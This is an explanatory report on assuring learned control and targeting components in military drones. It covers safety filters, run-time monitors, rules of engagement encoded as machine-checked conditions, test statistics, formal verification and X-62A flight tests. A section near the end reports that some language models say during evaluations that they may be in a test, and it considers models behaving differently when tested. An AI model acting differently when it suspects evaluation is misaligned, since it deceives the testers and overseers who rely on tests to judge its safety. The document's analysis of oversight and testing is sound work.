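Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor can override a controller whose actions it cannot predict. But it has an easier task than a limit on the use of force would, because the ground doesn't move and no pilot wants to hit it. A commander whose target is driving towards a border may very much want the drone to follow. If the limit had an off switch like the one that helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, the operator could simply turn it off. Engineers could give the operator a switch for terrain protection but reserve changes to the permitted area for a more senior officer.

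### Changing a command as little as possible

The second design is a filter, which adjusts an unsafe command instead of replacing the controller. Let *x* be the aircraft's state, including its position and speed. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when the aircraft is safely within a limit, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The safe set is

{*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}.

To keep the aircraft in this set, the filter restricts how fast *h* may fall, and the restriction tightens as *h* approaches zero. If *u* is the command and *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, the barrier condition is

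*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*),

where *γ* is a positive number called the gain. (Other increasing functions of *h* can replace *γh*, as long as they are zero when *h* is zero.) When the learned controller requests a command *u*₀, the filter sends the aircraft the command *u* that solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*).

The filter picks the command closest to the requested one from those that are safe and within the aircraft's abilities. If the requested command is already safe, the filter does not change it.

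Suppose a drone must stay at least 500 metres from a border and is now 900 metres away. Here *h* is the distance minus 500, or 400 metres. If the drone approaches at *v* metres per second, *h* falls at the same rate, so *ḣ* = −*v*. With a gain of 0.1 per second, the condition becomes

−*v* ≥ −0.1 × 400, or *v* ≤ 40.

The drone may therefore approach the border at no more than 40 metres per second. If the learned controller commands 50, the filter reduces it to 40, but it leaves a command of 30 unchanged. The limit falls to 20 metres per second at 700 metres, 5 at 550 metres and zero at the 500-metre margin. The drone can still fly along the border or away from it.

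With a higher gain, the filter would intervene less often but more abruptly. At a gain of 0.5, it would not restrain a drone approaching at 50 metres per second until the drone was 100 metres from the margin. To stay within the limit, the drone would then have to slow at 25 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. At a gain of 0.1, the filter would act 500 metres from the margin and require a fifth of that deceleration.

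This example assumes that the drone can change its closing speed instantly. Many controllers command acceleration instead, which has no immediate effect on *ḣ* if *h* depends on distance alone, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Engineers then need a function that includes speed, such as the distance to the margin minus the drone's stopping distance. A drone that approaches at 40 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs 400 metres to stop, so it reaches the edge of its safe set 400 metres from the margin. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its function would have to include the room it needs to turn.

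The guarantee also assumes that the mathematical model matches the aircraft. If the navigation system reports that the drone is 100 metres farther from the border than it is, the filter will allow 40 metres per second when the correct limit is 30. Engineers can add a margin for ordinary errors, but an enemy who transmits false navigation signals may cause much larger ones. When several limits apply at once, engineers must also show that at least one safe command always exists. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty in building such a filter is finding a large enough safe set with this property.

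### Arguing compliance with the airworthiness handbook

The US airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, largely assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined how a neural network with a filter could meet the handbook's criteria. Engineers conventionally verify the controller and the vehicle, and conclude from both that the aircraft is safe. If they also verify a filter, they can require less of the network.

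The researchers reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems. Only two needed this indirect argument. One requires a plan for integrating the system and verifying all its functions, and the argument could satisfy it without any stated limitation. The other requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards, and the argument could satisfy it only for hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. A filter that keeps the drone away from a border therefore provides no evidence about the risk that the drone will attack the wrong truck.

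The argument is roughly that every command from the network goes through the filter, that the filter passes on only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that the engineers have derived those constraints correctly. To support it, a programme would need 51 pieces of evidence. Eleven are proofs, equations or other mathematical analyses, and six are reviews by peers or experts. The list also includes the authority's approval of each safety constraint, which gives the authority a chance to ask whether the constraints cover the aircraft's role as well as its flight.

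Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design, so their paper offers a method of arguing for approval, and an authority would still have to accept the argument for a real aircraft. They also ran out of time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on control behaviour. A programme that uses the handbook's 2026 version would need to match the argument to the new criteria. The paper still shows how much evidence a filter needs, because engineers who use one don't have to verify everything the network might do, but must justify the model, the sensors, the constraints and the timing instead.

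### A learned wingman in formation flight

The Air Force Research Laboratory also analysed the hazards of using such a filter in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. A separate monitor would watch quantities such as airspeed and roll, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

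The analysts listed the accidents they wanted to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then asked how each command or report passed between parts of the system could be unsafe. A command might be wrong for the situation, missing, too early or late, or applied for too long or too short a time. This revealed problems that have little to do with the network. For example, the filter cannot guarantee separation if the crew switches it on when the wingman is already too close to the lead aircraft. The analysts therefore called for the starting conditions to be checked. They also required both aircraft to check whether the lead aircraft's reported position and other data were reasonable.

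If the filter fails, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, so its designers would need a different fallback. The safety pilot would also have to manage some risks that the filter does not, such as lingering in the lead aircraft's jet wash, and the analysts required that the pilot know this.

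None of the six hazards involves a weapon. The analysis comes closest to the use of force in its list of accidents, which includes a warning that entering prohibited airspace during real operations "might signal unintended aggression". The test would take place in daylight and good weather, with two aircraft and no enemy. These restrictions are sensible for a first test, but the requirements based on them are only a starting point for an armed aircraft in combat.

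Engineers could apply the same method to a weapon release. A release command would be unsafe if the object in the sight was not the one the operator selected, or if a bus had already driven into the blast area. The analysis would produce a clear requirement, such as "release only at the selected object", but it would not give engineers a sensor that can establish whether the object is the selected one.

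### Storing a network's known mistakes

Engineers can correct a network directly when they have a complete list of right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The full system's table of advice takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, but it makes some mistakes.

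To build a safety net, researchers at the German Aerospace Center ran their networks on every entry in the simplified tables and recorded the entries the networks got wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the system would round the aircraft's situation to the nearest entry and look for it in the smaller table. If the entry was there, the system would use the stored answer. Otherwise, it would use the network's.

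| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Share of that size taken up by corrections | about a third | 99.4% |

The combined system gives the right answer for every entry in the original table, however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a larger table of corrections. This guarantee is stronger than a high test score, but it covers only the points in the original table. Real aircraft fly between those points, and rounding to the nearest one could give different advice from the original method, which blends neighbouring entries. The simplified systems also hold some speeds constant and cover a smaller range of encounters, so a full version would be considerably larger.

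A safety net could help keep the drone from hitting other aircraft, but it is a poor fit for recognising targets, because there is no complete table of images with the right answers. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or more than a million trillion trillion, and a real camera image has vastly more.

### Which limits can a monitor enforce?

A run-time monitor needs a measurable limit and trustworthy input. Some limits on a strike drone meet both conditions much better than others.

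| Limit | What the monitor can check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 500 metres from the border | Position against a stored line | False position data |
| Fly no faster than 60 metres per second | Airspeed | A faulty sensor |
| Attack only between 06:00 and 08:00 | A clock | A wrong time setting |
| Attack only the truck the operator selected | Whether the tracker reports an unbroken track | The tracker moves to another truck without reporting it |
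| Attack only rocket launchers | The classifier's label | The same wrong label that led to the proposal |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm | No single quantity | The answer depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve |

In the first three rows, the monitor can use an input that doesn't come from the learned component. But to check whether an object is a rocket launcher, the monitor would need to recognise rocket launchers itself. A monitor that could do this reliably would probably be another neural network, with the same verification problems. The first network's confidence score doesn't help much either, since a network can give a wrong answer a high score.

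Whether a target is lawful also depends on facts outside the image. A truck may carry soldiers in the morning and wounded people in the afternoon. Whether the truck is the *intended* target depends on what the operator meant when selecting it. The monitor can't use the barrier condition to check either of these, because nobody has a function *h* that reliably turns negative when an attack becomes unlawful.

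Monitors can still catch some mistaken identities through measurable signs. If the tracker's mark jumps 60 metres in half a second, the truck would have had to travel at 120 metres per second, so the monitor can safely treat the jump as an error and block a release. This check would miss a switch between two trucks driving side by side behind a barn.

Limits on area and time also reduce the opportunities for error. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels two in every 100 civilian vehicles as military. If the drone encounters 500 civilian vehicles in a large area over a day, it will mislabel about ten. If its limits confine it to a valley where it encounters 20, it will mislabel 0.4 on average. By enforcing those limits, a monitor can prevent most of these errors without having to identify vehicles itself. This is probably the strongest argument for using monitors on armed aircraft, though it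 doesn't protect a civilian in the valley whose vehicle is mislabelled.

A monitor can measure the drone's distance to each place on a list of places it must not attack, such as hospitals and schools, but somebody has to keep the list accurate. Auto GCAS can rely on a terrain map for years, whereas a building's use can change in a day. An outdated list could repeat the reported mislabelling of the girls' school in Iran.

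### Rules of engagement as machine-checked conditions

Some proposals would go further and encode a commander's orders. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Law at the Speed of AI*, as part of a broader plan to connect AI systems to the people legally responsible for them. They call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A military planner would write a mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. An officer would then approve the plan to put it into force.

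Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock would check the proposed act against the rules. It could allow the act, deny it or refer it to a named commander. Some checks would be deterministic, such as whether a position lies inside an area. Others would need a judgement from a designated person or AI model. Certain kinds of attack might need separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

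The proposal's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four rules run on a dedicated chip in the drone. The chip blocks any manoeuvre that would break them, even when the radio link is down. Two more rules run on a remote system, which checks the drone's records once the drone reconnects. For military systems that lose contact, Blycha and colleagues propose limits on area, time and classes of target. Once a system reaches those limits, its authority to act lapses.

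This could address some routes to drift that a flight monitor misses. The interlock could check whether the installed model is the one that lawyers reviewed, and withdraw authority after an unauthorised update. Data could also carry a licence that lists who may receive it. The licence on the reconnaissance drone's data might allow it to send positions to a rescue centre but not to an artillery unit. A commander who wanted to use the positions for aiming would then need someone to change the licence, which would leave a record. An operator could still get around the licence by reading out the coordinates over the radio.

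The main objection is that a computer can apply a rule perfectly to false information, such as a classifier's wrong label. Blycha and colleagues accept that the commander and the legal officer must still decide who is a lawful target and whether civilian harm would be excessive. An AI model may only inform those decisions. Their proposal would also record who approved an attack, but it can't ensure that the officer thinks before approving it.

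Some orders are also hard to translate into rules. "Do not attack within 200 metres of this hospital" is easy to encode, but "attack the column selected at 06:00" does not specify whether a truck may still be attacked after it leaves the column and joins civilian traffic. Blycha and colleagues concede that poorly drafted rules can cause more harm than they prevent. Because the rules are software, anyone with permission to update them could also loosen them quickly.

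If the soldiers in a targeted truck surrender while the drone is out of contact, the law may require the attack to stop, but an order to stop cannot reach the drone until the link returns. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but does not remove it.

So far there is little evidence of how well the proposal would work. Simulations are under way, but their results are unpublished, and the proposal lacks a formal specification and a full analysis of how an enemy might attack the system. Blycha and colleagues leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

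A run-time monitor is most convincing for rules about area, time, permitted recipients and required approvals, which a computer can check without interpreting a scene. For anything that requires judgement, the monitor could refer the decision to a person and block the attack if nobody answers. A drone that lost its link would then return without attacking. An enemy could prevent such attacks by jamming the radio, so commanders would be under pressure to let the drone attack without a person's approval.

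## How much can testing and proof show before the aircraft enters service?

Testers can show that a behaviour exists, but they can only put an upper limit on how often an unseen behaviour might occur. One flight in which the hypothetical reconnaissance drone follows the wrong truck proves that it can make that mistake, but a thousand flights without the mistake do not prove that it never will. A safety case that depends on the drone never attacking a vehicle nobody selected therefore needs far more evidence than one that depends on its ability to track a truck by day.

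### The rule of three

Suppose the armed version of the drone attacks the wrong object in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean series, testers usually rule out every value of *p* that would have produced such a series less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

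(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* independent trials with no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The table shows how long a fleet of 500 aircraft would take to complete the trials if each aircraft flew 200 sorties a year and each sortie counted as one trial.

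| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Under four months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 years |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a drone that completes 300 trials without failure may fail far less often than once in 100. But a single failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then retrain the network to correct the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

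Civil aviation has a way to learn more from fewer trials. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe the European rules for automatic landing in poor visibility. An applicant can fly either at least 46 successful approaches, or 30 approaches while recording how far each one deviates from the ideal. By the same arithmetic, 46 successes in a row show, with 90% confidence, only that at least about 95% of approaches succeed. But if all 30 approaches end with a touchdown close to the same point, a landing hundreds of metres short is very unlikely, provided the errors follow the assumed distribution. Testers could treat the drone's position error this way. Misidentification is harder, because mistaking a bus for a rocket launcher is not an error whose size can be measured.

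### What counts as a trial?

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces three million in about 28 hours, but these amount to fewer than three million independent trials because consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene. Repeating a picture adds nothing, since a frozen network will give the same answer every time.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines a network's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the drone's classifier always mistakes a tractor with a long trailer for a rocket launcher and makes no other errors. If such tractors are one vehicle in 10,000 where the testers fly, the error rate is one in 10,000. At harvest time they may be one in 100, which would raise the error rate a hundredfold without any change to the drone. An enemy who discovers the mistake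 can raise the rate on purpose.

Even modest targets require many trials. Pai's example is a system that watches for no-entry signs and warns pilots who taxi towards a restricted area. A missed warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out. The learned component's target is still no more than two failures in 10,000 flights. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take 15,000 flights without a failure.

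### What simulation adds

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of test fights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* describes a Brazilian Air Force simulator that runs large batches of scenarios on demand. If each fight lasted five minutes and a thousand ran in parallel in real time, three million fights would take about ten days.

The resulting limit applies to the simulator, however, and holds in the real world only as far as the simulator matches it. The images must look like those from the real camera, the aircraft must fly like the real one, and the other people and vehicles must behave plausibly. In the Brazilian simulator, behaviour trees (hierarchies of rules) make aircraft follow standard combat behaviours. An agent that beats these aircraft a million times has been tested only against standard behaviours, and a real enemy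 will look for other tactics.

Live flights are the main check on these assumptions. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that when developers first flew learned agents in a real fighter, in December 2022, they had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly agents after training to measure such differences.

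Simulation is more useful when testers concentrate on dangerous scenes. Suppose a bus passes close to a rocket launcher on one sortie in 1,000, and testers simulate 3,000 varied versions of that scene. If the drone never attacks the bus, the upper limit on the rate of such attacks is one in 1,000 for the scene and one in a million for sorties overall. This takes 99.9% fewer trials than simulating ordinary sorties to reach the same limit, but it covers only this cause of error and depends on the estimate of how often the scene occurs. The simulator also can't show how the drone treats ambulances unless someone has included them.

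### Looking for functions nobody asked for

Because of these numbers, Pai explains, aviation software standards rely on a disciplined development process rather than failure probabilities. The main civil standard, DO-178C, includes a systematic search for unintended functions. Engineers link every detailed requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, a practice called traceability.

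Suppose the drone's conventional mission software contains a branch left over from another project that searches for a new target whenever the drone loses the old one. A reviewer who traces each piece of code back to its requirement will find no requirement for this branch. Testers can also notice it when they measure code coverage, because no test written from the requirements will have run it. The team then has to add a missing requirement, add a missing test or delete the branch. These checks are the best tools conventional assurance has against drift toward lethality, because they can find a dangerous function that has never operated.

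A learned tracker could have the same tendency to pick a new target without such a branch. The behaviour would be spread over parameters that also do the tracking the air force wants, so a reviewer could not delete it separately. Luettig and colleagues explain that engineers can trace a requirement as far as the training data, but a gap remains between the data and what the network does. Testers can measure how many of the network's artificial neurons a test activates, but studies have found that this does not show how thoroughly behaviour has been tested in the way code coverage does for conventional software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) had already concluded that training can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent.

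Luettig and colleagues' case study shows how easily tests can miss such behaviour. They trained a small network to identify coloured lights plugged into an aircraft computer from the way each light's voltage changed with current. The network identified every light in its training and validation data correctly. But it also labelled every motor and empty socket as a light, mostly with 100% confidence. A second network, trained to flag unfamiliar inputs, flagged the motors and empty sockets but missed an unfamiliar type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one. A truck classifier could likewise have a perfect test score and still label every ambulance as a military vehicle, if its training and test data contained no ambulances.

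Engineers can still trace the trained network to the one installed on the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the permitted error between the trained network and its installed version. If the tracker may be wrong by at most 20 metres and the trained version was never wrong by more than 18 on the test data, the installed version may differ from it by up to two metres on those data. This gives good evidence that the network on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests, but no evidence about inputs outside the test data. Valot and colleagues also note that EASA's guidance and the draft civil standard cover only functions whose failure would have minor or major effects, which excludes a weapon release that could kill someone.

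### What "no lethal behaviour beyond the role" would require

When a system doesn't fit the usual standards, an applicant can argue from more general principles. A group convened by the US civil aviation regulator, the FAA, has worked on three since 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published by NASA, explains them, though they are not official guidance. A product that has all three should be fit for approval:

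- *Intent*: the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what its stakeholders want, including what safety and regulations demand.
- *Correctness*: the product does what the record specifies under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the record does not require has "no unacceptable impact".

Innocuity comes closest of these to banning drift, but its definitions don't ban it. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which deals with failure conditions. The group defined these, in words taken from civil aviation guidance, as conditions that affect the aircraft or its occupants. A drone that flies perfectly but destroys a farmhouse doesn't meet this definition, because neither the aircraft nor any occupant is affected. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list the definition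 among the few parts specific to aviation and consider such parts easy to adapt. A military authority could add a failure condition in which the system applies force, or decides to, outside its approved role.

The requirement could then take a precise form. Let *S* be the set of all foreseeable situations, including faults, jamming and deception. For each situation *s* in *S*, let *A*(*s*) be the set of uses of force that the role permits. The authority would need evidence that

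for every *s* in *S*, any force the system applies or decides on belongs to *A*(*s*).

For the unarmed drone, *A*(*s*) is always empty. For the armed version, it might contain only an attack on the object the operator selected, inside the approved area and within ten seconds of the order. Writing *A*(*s*) and working out what belongs in *S* are both difficult. The hardest part is showing that the requirement holds for every situation in *S*, because tests only sample them.

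Innocuity alone would not be enough. The leftover search branch violates it because the branch isn't required. But a tracker that switches from one truck to another behind a barn is doing a required job badly, so it lacks correctness. If an artillery unit aims with the drone's tracks because nobody wrote down that it shouldn't, the fault is in the intent.

Sometimes engineers can show innocuity without understanding the network. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. Its developers could not fully show intent or correctness because their data might not have been representative, but they did establish innocuity. For the unarmed drone, which has no release mechanism, innocuity would be hardest to show for the position reports, because their impact depends on who receives them.

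### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a claim about a neural network holds for every input in a region. A program called a solver uses mathematics to analyse all those inputs at once, rather than running the network on examples. The classic test case is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce its table of advice. The inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. The output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

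Each property the solver checks combines a region of inputs with a condition on the network's answer. For example, the region could contain every case in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within three degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, and the condition could be that the network never answers "clear of conflict". The solver searches the region for an input that violates the condition. If it finds one, engineers have an exact case to investigate. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property for every point in the region. It may also run out of time before it does either.

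A toy network with one input shows how a finite calculation can cover infinitely many points. Suppose the input *x* lies between 0 and 6 and the output is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 2) − ½ max(0, *x* − 4).

Each "max" is a unit that stays at zero until its input becomes positive. The property is that *f*(*x*) never exceeds 3, and there are three cases:

1. If *x* is at most 2, both units are at zero, so *f*(*x*) = 0.
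2. If *x* is between 2 and 4, *f*(*x*) = *x* − 2, which is at most 2.
3. If *x* is at least 4, *f*(*x*) = ½*x*, which is at most 3.

The property therefore holds for every *x* in the region. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to examine one by one.

In 2017 researchers introduced Reluplex, a solver that avoids most of these combinations, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues describe it as the first solver of its type made for deep neural networks. Reluplex showed that proof was practical for small networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

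Later tools save time by calculating outer bounds on a network's answers. If the bounds exclude the forbidden answer, the tool has proved the property. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and an exact solver has to take over. One study of ACAS Xu combined both kinds of tool to compare a network with the original table across 304,000 small regions, but it had to hold both speeds constant and consider only one value for the time to closest approach.

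Progress since 2017 has been uneven. In their 2026 review, Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance that found none both complete (always able to reach an answer) and scalable. The networks they recommend for their own simplified systems have only three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each.

### Why "never treats a civilian as a target" resists proof

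A solver can check the ACAS Xu property because a few numbers define the dangerous region. A pilot's statement that "the other aircraft is less than 1,800 feet away" translates exactly into a numerical limit. To prove that the drone never treats a civilian as a target, engineers would need to define the set of all camera images that show civilians, and no list of limits on pixel values does this. A person in a field may be a farmer or a soldier, in sun or shadow, seen from any angle, and two images of a farmer may differ more from each other than from an image of a soldier.

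Engineers can't prove that a classifier sorts all images correctly into civilians and combatants, because they have no formula that defines the correct answer for every image. If they had one, they could use it instead of the network. They can prove narrower properties. For example, they might take one photograph of a bus and prove that the classifier still labels it a bus when the brightness of any or all pixels changes by up to 2%. This proof covers an enormous number of images and offers some protection against sensor noise. But it doesn't cover a photograph of the same bus from behind, because many of the pixels differ by much more than 2%.

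Engineers can prove much more about the conventional software that controls the weapon. The armed drone's simplified table of states has only twelve possible transitions, and a program can check every sequence of them. That check could prove that the drone never enters "attack" without an operator's command, whatever the learned components do, provided the code and hardware match the table. The proof would still hold if the tracker moved the label from the chosen truck to another, because it covers only whether the operator gave a command.

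### Fighters flown by learned agents

The best-known flight tests of learned agents used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four teams flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. By September 2023, it had completed 21 flights for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. That month, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. These began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

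According to Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video who reported no violations of the training rules, which cover safety and ethical norms. The agents in DARPA's earlier simulated contest did much worse, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision.

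These results are impressive, but they are weak statistical evidence. If each flight counts as an independent trial, 21 flights without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 13% per flight. Even that bound is generous, because the teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily and so were not testing a single system.

The agents also had help from "safety trips" in the aircraft's software, which kept it within permitted limits and helped to prevent collisions. Other trips dealt with weapons use. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, had built the training rules into the software that connected the agents to the jet. Bill Gray, a safety pilot, told The Air Current that the teams left the trips unchanged while they let "completely unproven robots" fly, so every test counted as low risk. The clean record is therefore good evidence for the combination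 of agents, trips and pilots, but weaker evidence that the agents would keep the rules by themselves. The Air Force does not appear to have published how often the trips intervened.

The flights also did not lead directly to certification. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said in the same video that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. An experimental aircraft with a pilot ready to take over can fly without such a pathway.

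The tests have since become more realistic. In May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*) used the aircraft to test a filter that gradually blends a pilot's commands with a recovery manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios, human pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and the filter stopped them every time. Fourteen attempts to cause a failure are stronger evidence than 14 ordinary flights, though all of these limits are measurable quantities.

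*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or contested conditions. The Air Force addressed the lack of sensors in April 2026, when agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel programme, engineers tested stronger safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Intercepts test whether an agent can find and reach a target, but not whether it would decline to attack an airliner.

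By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the regular fleet. The jet had a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use several of these jets to test teams of aircraft in combat beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a general and the DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

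### Models that suspect a test

All of this testing relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as on a mission. That assumption has become less safe with general-purpose language models, because some of them now output statements during evaluations that they might be in a test.

A model may suspect a test without behaving better because of it. But if a model suspected a test in 90% of trials and behaved differently each time, only 300,000 of three million clean trials would be informative about real missions. The limit from the rule of three would then rise from one in a million to one in 100,000.

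This concern matters little for the drone's tracker or a learned flight controller. A small network that turns pixels into positions has no general knowledge of tests to reason with. It may perform differently in a simulator, but only because the images differ. The concern applies to aircraft or ground stations that use a language model to plan missions, summarise intelligence on possible targets, or turn a commander's order into tasks for a group of drones. It also applies if engineers use such a model to write or check safety-critical code.

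Testers could make their scenarios harder for the model to recognise as tests by replaying data from real missions, including the uneventful hours. Designers could also build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the model behaving well. If the model can only propose targets, and separate software blocks any weapon release without an operator's command, a proof that the software does this holds whether or not the model detects a test.

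### Who will do the testing?

The United States has few test aircraft compared with the number of aircraft it plans to buy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* concluded that testing on the X-62A takes too much time and money to suit a plan for more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In April 2026, testers completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. At that rate, they would need about 890 flights to complete 3,000 intercepts, enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 if none failed. At eight flights a month, that would take about nine years. The converted F-16s should speed up testing, but not enough to show a failure rate of one in a million through flying alone.

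Independent oversight may shrink at the same time, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. That office already decides what new tests a changed weapon needs. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also require it to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures.

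A smaller office does not necessarily mean fewer flights, since the services and their contractors carry out most tests. Simulation could take over some routine work. But programme managers have schedules to meet, so somebody outside the programme needs to check whether 3,000 clean trials were independent or whether the simulated enemy was too predictable. Tests against an opponent who adapts are also the hardest to automate, because they need skilled people to spend days looking for ways to deceive the drone. If the office loses most of its budget and gains these duties, it will probably have to examine fewer systems.

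## How can the limits be checked once the aircraft is in service?

Any fault that testing misses will first appear in service. The air force that flies the hypothetical reconnaissance drone can inspect everything on it, but may be reluctant to find that a useful practice breaks the rules. The company that supplied the tracker understands it best but may never learn how crews use it. Other states have good reason to be suspicious, but they can usually see only the outside of the aircraft.

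### Model versions and payloads

Configuration control means recording which parts and software an aircraft should have, approving every change, and checking that the aircraft still matches the record. For the drone, the record would list the cameras, the mission software, the version of the tracker, its settings and the permitted payloads.

A technician can't recognise a neural network by looking at its parameters, so the record needs a cryptographic fingerprint. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 function. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. The authority stores the fingerprint of the tracker it approved. Before each flight, the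 drone's computer calculates the fingerprint of the installed tracker, and the mission software starts only if the two match.

Checking the fingerprint would catch an engineer who installed a retrained tracker without approval, or one aircraft that still had last month's version. It would miss changes to any file the fingerprint doesn't cover. If the fingerprint covered the network but not the settings, somebody could extend the tracker's search for a lost object from two seconds to ten minutes and the fingerprint would still match. Even an approved tracker can switch from one truck to another when they pass behind a barn, and the check wouldn't detect that. Malicious software on the drone could report the right fingerprint whatever was installed, so a separate, protected chip should calculate it.

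Payloads have no fingerprint, so ground crews have to compare the aircraft with its list of permitted loads. An inspection just before take-off would catch the technician's grenade, but not one that soldiers strapped on later at a forward airstrip. The drone's sensors might not detect the extra weight, because a half-kilogram grenade is only 0.5% of the weight of a 100-kilogram aircraft.

The Pentagon recently began requiring records of how its software was made. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding model turned out to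 omit a certain safety check, the air force could use these records to find every aircraft with code from that model.

### Recorded decisions

Fingerprints can't show how crews used the drone, so the air force also needs a log. A useful log would record each object the operator marked, the tracker's position reports, the images those reports were based on, and the address of every recipient. The data from a ten-hour sortie would fit on a memory card. If each report takes 100 bytes and the drone sends ten a second, the reports take up 36 megabytes, and video at four megabits a second adds 18 gigabytes.

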